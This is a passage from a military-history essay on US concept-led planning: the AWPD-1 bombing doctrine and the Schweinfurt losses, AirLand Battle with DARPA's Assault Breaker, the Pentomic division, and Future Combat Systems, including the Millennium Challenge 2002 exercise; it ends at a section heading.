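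The Survey's staff found that a limited number of crews had become extremely accurate before the war, but only on practice ranges. Over Germany, cloud, smoke screens and industrial haze hid the targets. Fighters forced the bombers to stay in formation and drop their bombs in a broad pattern, and anti-aircraft guns made crews hurry. If errors in combat had been 2.25 times as large as in practice, about half the bombs would have landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Over the whole war, about 20% did. In July 1943 the figure was 12.7%, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history.

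The Air Corps ran exercises that pitted bombers against fighters, but the conditions favoured the bombers. In 1930 the school still taught that bombers would need an escort if they met enemy fighters. Bombers then became much faster, while fighter design lagged. An umpire at exercises in 1931 reportedly concluded that fighters could no longer intercept bombers, so there was no point in developing fighters. In 1933 Henry Arnold, who later commanded the Army Air Forces, tested the P-26 fighter against the new B-12 bomber and reached a similar view of the fighters in service.

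Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, answered Arnold with eight pages of line-by-line criticism. Chennault objected that the P-26 was worse than the latest foreign fighters, while the B-12 was the best bomber in the world. The exercise had also used an artificial warning network and restricted the fighters' tactics. At Fort Knox that year, with a more complete network of ground observers, Chennault's fighters did intercept the bombers. Chennault concluded that fighters could catch bombers if they had enough warning, and that bombers deep in enemy territory would need an escort. The Air Corps's leaders ignored Chennault, whereas the US Navy gave up its direct route across the Pacific that same year because of a war game.

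Haywood Hansell, a former instructor who helped write AWPD-1, later said that the doctrine would "surely not have evolved" if the school had known about radar in 1935. Greer thinks the instructors would more probably have kept strategic bombing and added an escort. By 1941 the planners knew that the Germans were tracking aircraft by radio and that British fighters had defeated German bombers by day. They decided that the German bombers had carried too few guns, and hoped that better guns and armour would protect American bombers. This information was evidently not enough to make them give up the third premise.

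#### Why there was no escort

The school never ruled out escorts. In November 1933 it announced that it would continue to recommend developing an escort fighter. But most officers believed that engineers could not give a fighter the range of a bomber without making it unfit for combat. The air arm's budget was also small, and its leaders preferred to spend it on bombers.

AWPD-1 conceded that nobody had yet shown that bombers could defeat strong fighter opposition by day. It called neglecting escorts unwise and recommended building 13 of them for tests. The proposed escort was a heavily armed and armoured aircraft, slightly faster than the bombers, that would fly on the edges of the formation and shoot at attackers. In 1943 the Army Air Forces tried something similar with the YB-40, a B-17 modified as a "flying destroyer", but the official history calls its value dubious.

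### Schweinfurt

By the summer of 1943 the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, was large enough to attack targets deep in Germany. Allied commanders had made the aircraft industry its first priority and added ball bearings, which nearly all machinery needs, to its targets. About half of Germany's bearings came from around one town, Schweinfurt. AWPD-1 had not listed bearings, but they looked like the sort of critical point the school had taught its students to find.

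On 17 August one force set out for Schweinfurt and another for the Messerschmitt fighter factory at Regensburg. They were supposed to divide the German defences, but bad weather over the English bases delayed the Schweinfurt force by about three and a half hours. German fighters attacked the Regensburg force, landed to refuel and rearm, and then attacked the Schweinfurt force, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Regensburg/Schweinfurt, August 17, 1943*. On 14 October the Eighth Air Force went back to Schweinfurt. Its escorts turned back near Aachen, about 240 miles from the British coast, and German fighters then attacked the bombers all the way to the target and back to the Channel.

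| | 17 August (both targets) | 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers sent | 376 | 291 |
| Bombers that attacked | 315 | 228 |
| Bombers lost | 60 | 60 |
| Loss rate among those sent | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Chance of surviving 25 such missions | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The raid figures come from the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. In August the Schweinfurt force lost 36 aircraft, as the Survey's summary records, and the Regensburg force lost the other 24. The official history mistakenly swaps these two figures. A crew's tour in 1943 was 25 missions, so if a fraction *r* of the bombers is lost on each mission, the chance of finishing a tour is (1 − *r*)<sup>25</sup>.

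No crew flew all 25 of its missions to Schweinfurt, so the real odds of finishing a tour were better than the last row suggests, but still poor. In late July the Eighth Air Force lost about 5.3% of the bombers it sent on each mission, a rate at which 26% of crews would finish. During the three weeks after the August raid it kept to nearer targets, with fighter escort most of the time, and lost just under 4%. At 4%, 36% of crews would finish. AWPD-1 had allowed for losing 20% of aircraft a month at eight missions each, which gives almost exactly even odds of finishing a tour. In October the Eighth lost bombers about seven times as fast per mission as the planners had assumed.

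In the week that ended with the October raid, the Eighth lost 148 bombers, about 40% of the number it had ready for combat on an average day in September. Commanders then suspended attacks beyond the range of fighter escort.

#### What the raids achieved

The August raid cut output in the ball department of one large plant from 140 tons in July to 50 in September. In October, 88 bombs hit factory buildings directly. Allied analysts estimated that Germany had lost more than half its capacity to make bearings, but the raid had damaged about 10% of the machines. Roofs and walls fell in, but machine tools are hard to destroy. The Germans drew on their stocks, redesigned equipment to use other bearings and moved production elsewhere. The Survey's staff found no evidence that the bearing attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. They thought prompt further raids might have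 made the shortage critical, but the Eighth could not go back for four months.

Poor information had made the losses easier to accept. On 14 October bomber crews claimed to have shot down 186 fighters, while German records show 38 lost in combat. Five days earlier they had claimed 122, against 14 in the German records. Several gunners had probably fired at the same aircraft and each counted it. In June British and American commanders had called the battle over Kiel a great victory, although 22 of 60 bombers were lost. Combat was testing the third premise every week by then, but the commanders were judging the results by badly inflated claims of German losses.

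### Fighters first, then oil

The first remedy was an extra fuel tank. In July 1943 American escort fighters were using makeshift paper tanks that did not work above 22,000 feet. With better tanks, the P-47 could escort bombers for 340 miles by late August. The P-38 had a range of 520 miles in the autumn. The P-51 arrived in December, and by March 1944 its tanks let it fly about as far as the bombers were likely to go.

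Commanders also changed the fighters' orders. Escorts had stayed with the bombers to protect them, but in early 1944 they were told to provoke the German fighters and attack them at every opportunity. Pilots claimed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of the year. These claims may be unreliable, but German generals told the Survey that the Luftwaffe had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings on D-Day.

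Bombing the aircraft factories contributed less to air superiority than the planners would have expected. Germany accepted 39,807 new aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the raids on its factories, but it could not replace its experienced pilots. The bombers probably contributed more by drawing German fighters into battle than by hitting the factories that made them.

With the Luftwaffe beaten, the bombers could return to the same target until it stopped working. The main attack on synthetic oil came after D-Day. Output of aviation fuel from the synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. The Germans worked as hard to repair these plants as they had the bearing factories, but the plants were too big and complex to move. The largest, Leuna, took 22 attacks and 6,552 bomber flights over a year. AWPD-1 had allowed about 1,080 flights to destroy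 a target, followed by an occasional small raid to prevent repairs.

British and American attacks on railways and canals had an even wider effect. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in August 1944 to 214,000 in March 1945. Germany depended on coal, which the railways could no longer deliver. The Survey's staff called these attacks the decisive blow to the German economy.

### A wrong concept or an unfinished one

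Pfeffer, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that some historians see the August losses as proof that unescorted daylight precision bombing failed as a strategy. Other evidence supports that view too. Bombing was much less accurate than the planners had assumed, and in 1941 the German economy was running far below its limit. Much of its industry worked a single shift, and arms production tripled after early 1942. The Allies also won by invading, and nobody can now show that bombing alone would have been enough.

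Pfeffer disagrees with those historians and denies that ignorance or hubris explains the lack of fighter escort. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1* points out that the planners expected a full offensive to begin only in April 1944 and then to take six months. On this view, the 1943 raids were not a fair test, because the force was a fraction of its planned size. The Survey is consistent with this view, since it says Schweinfurt disproved the unescorted bomber "so far as a small force was concerned". Greer, in a study for the Air Force's own historical division, writes that the results of the air war confirmed the doctrine.

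A larger force would have helped, but perhaps not enough. If a force of 1,000 bombers had lost 60, the loss rate would have been 6%, and at that rate only 21% of crews would have finished a tour. German fighters could also land and attack again, as they did in August, so a larger force might well have lost more than 60.

The defenders' best evidence is about the targets. German industries did depend on one another, as the industrial web theory held. When the synthetic oil plants stopped, Germany also lost most of its synthetic nitrogen, and its factories began filling shells partly with rock salt. The planners had made electric power their first priority, estimating that about 50 power stations provided 40% of German capacity. The Survey's staff later found that 45 large stations provided almost 40%, and that losing them would have seriously affected war production. The Allies never made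 power stations a priority, partly because they wrongly believed that the grid could replace power lost in one area with power from another.

The first premise held up well, and the third was wrong. The second and fourth came true only in a weaker form, which required far more bombs than planned and repeated attacks on the same places. The Allies dropped more than three times as much bomb tonnage on Germany in the second half of 1944 as in all of 1943. These departures from the plan are too large for the concept to be described as sound but missing one part.

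The lack of a long-range fighter was also a consequence of the concept. As long as officers believed that bombers could protect themselves, they saw such a fighter as a useful extra that could wait for a bigger budget. Greer thinks the Air Corps could have avoided some of its wartime losses by acting on Chennault's conclusions in 1933.

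## AirLand Battle and Assault Breaker, 1973–1991

Thirty years after the Schweinfurt raids, the US Army began work on a concept that depended on weapons it didn't yet have, while Pentagon researchers tried to build them.

NATO planners expected a Soviet attack on West Germany to come in waves, or echelons. The leading divisions would try to break the defence, and fresh divisions would then advance through any gap. One NATO battalion might face 120 tanks within half an hour, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*. NATO had counted on small nuclear weapons to stop such an attack. By the 1970s Soviet nuclear forces had made that plan much more dangerous, and American officials doubted that European governments would agree to use the weapons before the front collapsed.

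The Middle East war of October 1973 made NATO's position look worse. Egyptian infantry destroyed Israeli tanks with cheap guided missiles, and Soviet-made air defences were highly effective against Israeli aircraft. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) reports that the two sides together lost more tanks and artillery in 18 days than the US Army had in Europe. General William DePuy, who studied the war for the Army, wrote in 1974: "What can be seen, can be hit. What can be hit can be killed." But NATO could use accurate weapons too.

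### From Active Defense to AirLand Battle

DePuy was the first head of the Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which the Army created in 1973. In 1976 he issued a new edition of the Army's main manual, *Operations*, whose first page stressed winning the land battle, according to the U.S. Army's *Active Defense gives way to AirLand Battle* (2023). The manual's method became known as Active Defense. NATO units would move between successive defensive positions, wearing down the attackers with guided weapons and forcing them into a few corridors, as The National Interest's *AirLand Battle* describes it. Planners expected a short war because both sides would soon run out of equipment and ammunition.

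Many officers objected that Active Defense let the Soviet army choose where the main fight would happen. Critics also thought it relied too much on firepower and too little on manoeuvre. It was weakest against the later waves, because a commander who had moved most of his troops to stop the leading divisions would have few left for the next ones.

General Donn Starry had helped write the 1976 manual as head of the Army's armour school. He then commanded a corps in Germany that would have had to fight by it, and took over TRADOC in 1977. Starry proposed attacking the later waves while they were still on their way to the front.

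Such attacks could help even if they only caused delay. Under Lanchester's square law, which interwar naval planners used to compare fleets, a defender with 10 units loses to 14 that arrive together (100 against 196) but can narrowly beat two groups of seven that arrive one after the other (100 against 49 + 49). Real divisions don't follow the law exactly, but the example shows why Starry cared about when Soviet reinforcements arrived as well as how many there were.

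In a March 1981 article, summarised in the Dupuy Institute's *Extending the Battlefield* (2017), Starry called deep strike "an absolute necessity to winning". Long-range weapons would be scarce, so commanders had to coordinate these strikes closely with the fighting at the front. Starry also wanted the concept to tie together the new weapons entering the force, which made this concept-led planning in the full sense. The 1982 edition of *Operations* made the concept official as AirLand Battle, although the Army still had no conventional missile that could strike deep targets well.

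Kaufman, in *Continuity and Evolution*, argues that the record does not support the usual story that the Army rejected Active Defense once DePuy had retired. Starry's part in both manuals is good evidence for Kaufman's view, and so is AirLand Battle's continued emphasis on accurate weapons, which DePuy had believed in. The U.S. Army's *AirLand battle emerges* adds that the effort extended to the training and equipment the new doctrine needed.

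### A missile that could find tanks

The weapons programme began with Leland Strom, a radar expert at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), rather than with Starry. In 1975 Strom suggested attacking tanks the way air defenders attack aircraft, with a radar that tracks both the target and the missile. DARPA funds risky military research, and Britain later used it as a model for its own agency, ARIA. It at first declined to pay for a programme based on Strom's idea because the work would mostly combine existing technologies. In 1976 a panel of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that nobody had made an organised attempt to combine them, and recommended trying.

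William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, set up the Assault Breaker programme in 1978. He wanted American forces to see every valuable target, hit every target they could see, and destroy every target they could hit. This is nearly the same as DePuy's sentence from 1974.

The technology also influenced the concept. Starry had heard briefings on using neutron bombs against massed Soviet tanks, but doubted that NATO would use nuclear weapons early enough. He noticed that the new weapons were becoming accurate enough to destroy the tanks with conventional explosives. The researchers and the doctrine writers were therefore working on the same problem and borrowing from each other.

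The ground-launched version of Assault Breaker would work as follows.

1. An aircraft circles behind the front line with a radar called Pave Mover. In one mode the radar makes a detailed image of the ground, and in the other it picks out moving vehicles.
2. The aircraft sends its data to a ground station. Staff there look for targets, and a commander decides whether to attack.
3. A launcher fires a missile towards the place where the tanks should be when it arrives. At first the missile steers by its own instruments.
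4. The radar tracks the missile and the tanks, and sends the missile corrections.
5. The missile opens near the tanks and releases its submunitions, small weapons that find their own targets.
6. Each submunition searches the ground and attacks a tank from above, where the armour is thin.

The corrections in step 4 matter because the tanks keep moving while the missile is in the air. At 30 kilometres an hour, a column travels 1.5 kilometres during a three-minute flight. One of the submunitions could search a strip only 500 to 1,000 metres wide, so without a correction it might never pass over the tanks.

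Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman (1991), in *DARPA Technical Accomplishments Volume II*, explain that the designers worked backward from the submunitions. The area a submunition could search determined the "basket", the region of space and time in which the missile had to release it, and the basket determined how accurate the missile's guidance had to be.

The programme tested two kinds of submunition. General Dynamics built one that glided a few hundred metres above the ground, scanned for a tank's heat and flew into the tank. Avco's Skeet scanned as it fell towards the ground and fired a metal slug at a tank from about 100 metres away. The gliding type searched about 50 times as much ground but cost five to ten times as much, so it covered five to ten times as much ground per dollar. Skeet made more sense if the radar could guide the missile very close to the tanks.

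Robert Fossum, DARPA's director, approved the programme but considered the system fragile because it linked so many untested parts. Congress's auditors had similar doubts, and GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) counts 11 steps that all had to succeed. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work 57% of the time, and at 90% each, only 31%. Firing more missiles would make up for some failures, but not if the enemy jammed the radar or shot down the aircraft carrying it.

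### Five tanks in the desert

DARPA sensibly tested the parts of this risky programme separately before combining them, and hired two competing contractors for each of the main ones. After submunitions that used short-wavelength radar to find tanks failed their free-fall tests in 1980, DARPA dropped them and continued with heat-seeking ones. Both missiles, one based on the Patriot and the other on the Lance, were accurate enough. The radar's software was much harder to write than expected and delayed the programme by about a year.

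The plan was to fire six missiles of each type at White Sands in New Mexico: two to check accuracy, two at stationary tanks and two at moving ones. The last tests, in late 1982, included several failures. In the final one, five General Dynamics submunitions each hit a different tank, but Skeet hit nothing.

Van Atta and colleagues concluded in 1991 that this proved the main technical features of the concept. But the tanks were stationary, and a ground radar replaced Pave Mover, so the test was easier than real use would have been. Five hits is also a small sample. A submunition with a 55% hit rate would hit five out of five about once in 20 attempts. Accounts differ on how the submunitions were delivered. The 1991 history describes tests that combined them with the missiles, but Van Atta and colleagues wrote in 2003 that aircraft had dropped them. War on the Rocks gives a more favorable account,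 in which a 1981 demonstration destroyed tanks 90 miles away.

The tests also left out much of what an enemy would do. In 1981 GAO reported that DARPA planned to simulate the command and communication links instead of testing them, and that an Army study had called the test conditions benign. The radar could not yet distinguish tanks from less valuable vehicles. That would have mattered in Germany, where radar operators on an earlier surveillance aircraft had noticed that they were picking up traffic on the autobahn.

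Even a perfect test would have left much engineering to do. General Donald Keith, who oversaw Army research, told Congress in 1981 that nobody had yet made the heat sensor and warhead small enough to fit together in a missile. Skeet, which had missed every tank in the last tests, eventually entered service, while the General Dynamics submunition that had hit all five never did.

### The parts and the whole

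By 1984 DARPA had spent about $205 million on Assault Breaker, its radar and related studies, and the services had spent nearly $200 million on corresponding programmes. The services then chose to develop the parts rather than build the combined system.

| Part | Role in Assault Breaker | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar aircraft | Find tanks and steer missiles to them | JSTARS, a converted Boeing 707 that tracked vehicles but did not steer missiles |
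| Missile | Carry anti-tank submunitions and take corrections in flight | ATACMS, an Army missile that entered service with bomblets for softer targets |
| Submunitions | Find and destroy tanks far behind the front | Aircraft carried Skeet from the 1990s; the Army cancelled its own missile-borne version, a newer design called BAT, in 2003 |
| Intelligence centre | Combine reports from many sensors | DARPA never joined it to the missile tests, but a test system stayed in use in Europe |

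The combined system made each service depend on the other. The Army would fire missiles using radar on an Air Force aircraft, and GAO found that Army officials worried the aircraft would be busy elsewhere when they needed it. The Air Force would have to spend money helping the Army hit targets that Air Force pilots wanted to attack themselves. Air Force weapons developers also preferred cruise missiles, which could circle while looking for a target, to the ballistic missiles that DARPA had tested.

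Cost made this harder. The services' preliminary estimate for covering two American corps in Europe was $5.3 billion. That included only five radars, and Pentagon analysts thought many more might be necessary. The Army was already buying new tanks and helicopters, and the Air Force F-15 and F-16 fighters. A senior Army general reportedly told a DARPA manager in 1978 that the Army didn't like missiles.

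Starry and General William Creech, who headed the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, supported the work, but neither controlled the whole budget of his own service, let alone the other's. Dowding was in a much stronger position in 1940 because his command ran both the filter room and the fighters. Van Atta and colleagues concluded that a joint system this ambitious needed the Secretary of Defense as its advocate.

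#### The 31 Initiatives

On 22 May 1984 Generals John Wickham and Charles Gabriel, the Army and Air Force chiefs of staff, signed an agreement on how to divide such work. Its 31 initiatives ranged from air defence and combat rescue to joint target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deep Strife*. The Air Force would fly a single type of radar aircraft, JSTARS, with dedicated support for Army commanders. This addressed the Army's main worry. "We never had that before," an Army general told the Senate the next year.

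The two chiefs settled the missile question by having the Army build a ground-launched ballistic missile and the Air Force an air-launched cruise missile. By September the Air Force had withdrawn its staff from the joint missile office. The Army designed its missile, ATACMS, to fit a rocket launcher it was already buying, so the missile did not need new units and was much easier to accept. The Air Force's cruise missile rose in price from an estimated $728,000 each in 1986 to more than $2 million in 1994, and the Pentagon cancelled it.

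Under the agreement, the services therefore kept the shared radar but gave up on the shared weapon. Their arguments continued, and in 1988 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sorting Out the AirLand Partnership* described differences they still had to resolve as they put AirLand Battle into practice.

NATO adopted a related plan, Follow-on Forces Attack, in November 1984. Some Europeans feared that it would take money and attention away from the front, depend on technology that would fail in battle, and force them to buy American equipment. German officials worried that firing ballistic missiles deep into Soviet-held territory might start a nuclear war on German soil.

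#### How much did Assault Breaker change?

DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the programme with laying the foundation for JSTARS and several other successful systems. Van Atta and colleagues were less sure in 1991. They pointed out that the services could be described as following plans that predated Assault Breaker, since the Army had wanted to replace its Lance missile and the Air Force had wanted a cruise missile.

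The case that DARPA influenced JSTARS is fairly strong, because the Army gave up its own helicopter radar and agreed to depend on an Air Force aircraft. The case is weaker for ATACMS, because the Army would probably have built some long-range missile anyway. The concept specifically called for a missile that could stop moving tanks far behind the front, and neither service had one when the Soviet Union collapsed.

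The programme may also have affected Soviet planning, even though nobody fielded the weapon. War on the Rocks reports that Nikolai Ogarkov, the Soviet chief of staff, recommended a pause in military procurement after learning of the American advances. But Ogarkov was also responding to NATO's wider modernisation, so it is hard to say how much of his recommendation was due to Assault Breaker.

### The 1991 Gulf War

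American forces first used JSTARS and ATACMS in combat in early 1991, when a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The ground war lasted 100 hours. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article otherwise sceptical of promises about new weapons, treats the victory as evidence that the American investment in precision weapons and sensors had worked. It also notes that the Iraqi forces were modelled on Soviet ones. The victory encouraged later American attempts to design an army around information.

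The radar did very well. Two JSTARS aircraft, both still in development, flew 49 missions. During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, they detected about 80 Iraqi vehicles coming up behind the attack, and coalition aircraft stopped them. JSTARS later followed Iraqi columns retreating from Kuwait City and helped aircraft destroy them.

Khafji was the closest the war came to Starry's original problem, because a radar found reinforcements on the move and the coalition stopped them before they reached the fight. But the whole Iraqi column was smaller than the force a single NATO battalion might have met in half an hour. Piloted aircraft also carried out the attack, whereas Assault Breaker was meant to provide an alternative to sending aircraft over enemy territory. During the war, the Army fired 32 ATACMS missiles at air defences, supply sites, artillery positions and bridges, and none carried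 anti-tank submunitions.

According to reading notes on Krepinevich's *The Origins of Victory*, the book attributes the victory to how the coalition combined its new systems, not to any one of them. The notes also record that precision warfare struggled against mobile targets, the kind of target Assault Breaker was meant to deal with.

The Gulf War is encouraging but indirect evidence for AirLand Battle. The doctrine's emphasis on manoeuvre suited the coalition's wide sweep around the Iraqi defences. However, Starry had wanted deep strikes and the close battle to happen together because NATO would have no choice. In 1991 the coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before its main ground attack, and they mostly stayed in place and could do little about it.

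It had also had more than five months to prepare. The Army ordered more ATACMS missiles in September 1990 and sent the first unit that had them to Saudi Arabia instead of Germany. NATO planners had feared a surprise attack that would leave no time even to bring up reserves. The Soviets would have had a much stronger air force than Iraq and far more ways to jam or attack the radar aircraft. Tanks would also have been much harder to pick out among Germany's forests, towns and civilian traffic than in the desert, which offered few places to hide.

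JSTARS gained limited experience of European conditions during the peacekeeping operation in Bosnia in 1995–96. It coped with bad weather and rough terrain, but Pentagon testers found that it broke down too often and had trouble reaching its normal altitude. With a heavy fuel load, it needed about 11,000 feet of runway, while the NATO standard was 8,000.

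## The Pentomic Army and Future Combat Systems

AirLand Battle called for missiles the US Army did not yet have, but its divisions could still fight without them. In the 1950s and again around 2000, the Army took a bigger risk by reorganising or re-equipping itself around an untested premise.

### Five battle groups for a nuclear war

In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger armies. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* explains that this promised deterrence without the burden of huge standing forces. But the policy left the Army short of money and unsure of its role, since the Air Force would deliver most of the weapons. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, responded with a division designed for the nuclear battlefield. The Army began adopting it in 1956 and called it "Pentomic", from the Greek for five and "atomic".

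Planners expected both sides to use small nuclear weapons against troops. Soldiers who massed for an attack or held a continuous line would make an easy target. Units would therefore stay scattered, come together briefly to exploit a nuclear strike, and scatter again. The old infantry division had three regiments. The Pentomic division had five battle groups of about 1,400 men each, so if a bomb destroyed one, the division would lose a fifth of its infantry instead of a third. The division also had its own nuclear rockets.

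Spreading out made the division much harder to command. Previously, a regimental commander directed three battalions, each with its own headquarters. The battle group had no battalions, so its commander had to personally direct up to five rifle companies and a mortar battery, over a much larger area and with unreliable radios. The division also had too little conventional artillery for a long fight without nuclear weapons, and only enough armoured carriers to move one battle group at a time. In 1961 the Army decided to replace the design with divisions of three brigades, which again contained battalions.

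Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, calls the Pentomic Army the clearest warning against organising a force around a new technology. Plummer argues that the battle groups were too small for prolonged combat and that the Army gave up real fighting ability for an imagined future. Plummer also says the United States soon abandoned the use of tactical nuclear weapons, but that is too strong, because NATO still counted on them in the 1970s. The Army erred by preparing so exclusively for nuclear war that its divisions were poorly suited to any other kind, and the command problems would have remained even in a nuclear war.

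*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* summarises political scientist Kendrick Kuo's argument that innovation is riskiest when a country's commitments outgrow its resources, because leaders are then tempted by anything that promises to achieve more with less. Taylor's Army fits that description well.

### Anywhere in 96 hours

Future Combat Systems (FCS) began with the Army's worry that it deployed too slowly. It had taken six months to build up its forces before the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1999 it was still getting ready in Albania while aircraft fought the Kosovo war without it. That October, General Eric Shinseki, the new chief of staff, promised that the Army would be able to put a brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours, a division in 120 hours and five divisions in 30 days.

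RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned after the cancellation, traces how this promise led to a design.

1. An enemy who has just seized territory is weakest before digging in, so American ground forces must arrive within days.
2. Large transport jets need long runways and plenty of parking space, and many countries have few airfields with either. The force must therefore also be able to use the C-130, a smaller propeller aircraft that can land on rough strips.
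3. A C-130 can carry about 20 tons, so each armoured vehicle must weigh less than that. The M1 Abrams tank weighs more than 60.
4. A vehicle that light cannot carry a tank's armour, so its crew must find the enemy first and destroy them from a distance.
5. Crews can do this only if a wireless network constantly combines reports from drones, ground sensors and other vehicles.

The Army therefore set out to buy a whole brigade at once. The plan eventually included 18 kinds of vehicle, drone, sensor and weapon, plus the network and the soldier. The first three steps concerned transport, but the fifth needed a network that nobody had built, and the crews' lives would depend on it. Heavy armour protects a crew even when the enemy surprises it, which is when information is most likely to be missing.

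The 96-hour figure came from the chief of staff's office, and former officials told RAND that nobody had validated it. A 2001 RAND study found that the large jets alone could not meet it, which made the C-130 essential in theory. The Army also compared sending C-130-sized vehicles from Washington state to landlocked Afghanistan by air and by sea, and found that the sea route was significantly faster.

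The C-130 was originally a stand-in for a large aircraft that could take off vertically. In war games from 1997 onwards, officers had imagined hundreds of these aircraft flying armoured units deep into enemy territory. Each would eventually have needed to lift about 30 tons, compared with 5 for the Marines' V-22. In 2002 the Army removed the aircraft project from its long-term budget but kept the concept that depended on it.

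These war games were meant to raise issues for further study, but their sponsors were sometimes tempted to say that the games had validated the concepts. Most of the games assumed a large conventional war. In 1933, the US Navy had learned from a war game that its route across the Pacific would fail. According to RAND, the Army's games instead entrenched ideas that engineers had barely examined.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

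A much larger exercise, Millennium Challenge, tested similar ideas from 24 July to 15 August 2002, as the Army was finishing its first full draft of how an FCS brigade would fight. Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts for all the services, ran the exercise. It used both simulations and real units, involved about 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. Blue, the American side, was supposed to use better information and faster decisions to overwhelm Red, a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

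Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. He expected Blue to intercept radio messages, so Red sent orders by motorcycle courier and used light signals to launch aircraft. When Blue's fleet approached and issued an ultimatum, Red attacked first. It fired more cruise missiles than the ships could stop and sent in swarms of small boats, some packed with explosives. Accounts put Blue's losses at 16 to 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

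The controllers refloated the fleet and carried on. They made Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and stopped Red from shooting at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper discovered that Red's staff were receiving instructions that contradicted his own, and stepped down as commander. He feared that the Pentagon would treat unproven concepts as validated.

The organisers had a reasonable defence of the restart. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that stopping after an early defeat would have wasted nearly two weeks of experiments. Paratroopers and ships were available only on fixed dates, and the services wanted to practise many things besides defending a fleet. Joint Forces Command also denied rigging the result.

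But Pace's argument doesn't justify the constraints. Players can still learn from a restarted game, as long as the first result counts and the enemy can win again. Once Red could not shoot at the landing force, a successful landing was very weak evidence that the concept worked. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its own report that the controllers had restricted Red so much that the outcome was scripted.

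Red's success showed that an enemy could avoid the sensors by staying off the radio, which directly challenged FCS. It doesn't prove that the concept was hopeless, because it was one simulated attack and simulations can misjudge how well ships defend themselves. Nine months after the attack, the Pentagon approved FCS for full development, and it still relied on information in place of armour.

### Vehicles too heavy to fly

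The Army's transport engineers warned about weight well before that approval. In June 2002 they calculated that a C-130 with its own armour and a normal fuel reserve could carry no more than 34,000 pounds, or 17 tons, into an assault landing. In August they pointed out that Army combat vehicles usually gain weight in service, and advised planners to allow for 25% growth. The Army nevertheless set the vehicle weight limit at 19 tons. A 19-ton vehicle that grew by 12.5% would weigh 21.4 tons, and a common model of C-130 could fly it only 30 nautical miles, even in ideal conditions. If the vehicle grew by 25%, the aircraft could not deliver it.

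In June 2003, a month after the approval, the lightest of the eight planned vehicles was already at 21.5 tons when stripped down for flight. The heaviest, a mobile gun, was at 25.3 tons stripped and 29.2 tons ready to fight. Adding armour led to what engineers called a "death spiral", because a heavier vehicle needs a bigger engine and stronger suspension, which add weight of their own.

The official limit for flight stayed at 19 tons until the programme ended. The Army relaxed other requirements to protect it.

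| Requirement | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Weight when ready to fight | Under 20 tons | 24 tons, then 27, then 30 or more |
| Time from landing to full fighting condition | 30 minutes | 4 to 6 hours, with lifting equipment |
| Fuel on board during the flight | Three-quarters of a tank | A quarter of a tank |
| People on board during the flight | Crew and passengers | Crew only |
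| Protection from heavy machine guns on landing | Built in | Only after the crew adds armour |

After these changes the vehicles no longer suited the original plan, which was for the brigade to land close to the enemy and fight on arrival. If crews needed up to six hours to bolt on armour, the brigade would have to land much further away, and the enemy could attack while they worked.

Some officials later said nobody had taken the C-130 requirement literally. Joseph Yakovac, who managed the programme from 2001 to 2003, called it a "stretch goal" that kept the weight down, and said the Army never meant to fly the vehicle intact. Others in the Army insisted for years that they needed to fly it. An ambitious target can help designers, but this one was a formal requirement, so engineers had to give up fuel, passengers and protection for a flight that some of their managers did not expect to happen.

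### The network and the calendar

FCS depended on radios that other Pentagon programmes were developing. Its requirements named the Joint Tactical Radio System family as the main radio, which discouraged people from looking for a simpler substitute. But FCS and the radio programmes had written their requirements separately. The vehicle radio would not work across the range of temperatures FCS expected, and officials described the gaps for the handheld version as "show stoppers". For several years engineers on the radio programmes could not talk to their FCS colleagues, because their managers did not want news of technical problems to spread.

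The network was also supposed to combine reports from different sensors quickly and automatically. This proved so difficult that the Army kept reducing its requirements. Too little bandwidth also slowed the exchange of data. Each of these problems weakened the case for thin armour, but the vehicles still had to be light enough to transport by air.

A rushed schedule made it harder to catch such conflicts. The Army had planned to compare industry designs until 2006, but in September 2001 it brought the approval for full development forward by three years. A new office at Fort Knox began drafting the requirements in March 2002, and by mid-July it had more than 550. Army branches, such as armour and intelligence, wrote many of them in great detail. The office rarely overruled the branches, so engineers had little freedom to make one vehicle worse to improve the brigade as a whole. The office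 also expected DARPA to check whether the requirements were feasible, which the agency was not equipped to do.

Once a requirement was official, the programme usually took six to 18 months just to decide on a proposed change. For example, the Army required all FCS ammunition to survive the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Ammunition engineers thought this was impractical, but they did not get an exception until 2009.

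#### Insurgents and roadside bombs

The Army's planners foresaw enemies who would hide among civilians and attack at close range, but they assumed that a brigade able to beat a modern army could beat anyone. Reviewers at the Defense Intelligence Agency objected that a network that could find tanks in the open might not find insurgents in a city or reveal their intentions. They called the result "an insatiable and unrealistic requirement" for intelligence. The Fort Knox office replied that the review covered only the most important requirements, and that the office had never assumed FCS would detect every threat.

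Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan exposed the problem, because a crew that does not know about a buried bomb depends on the vehicle's hull for protection. Senior leaders eventually ordered V-shaped hulls, which deflect blasts, but they had to bypass the requirements process. Official threat assessments still did not treat insurgents and roadside bombs as the top priority.

### The bill

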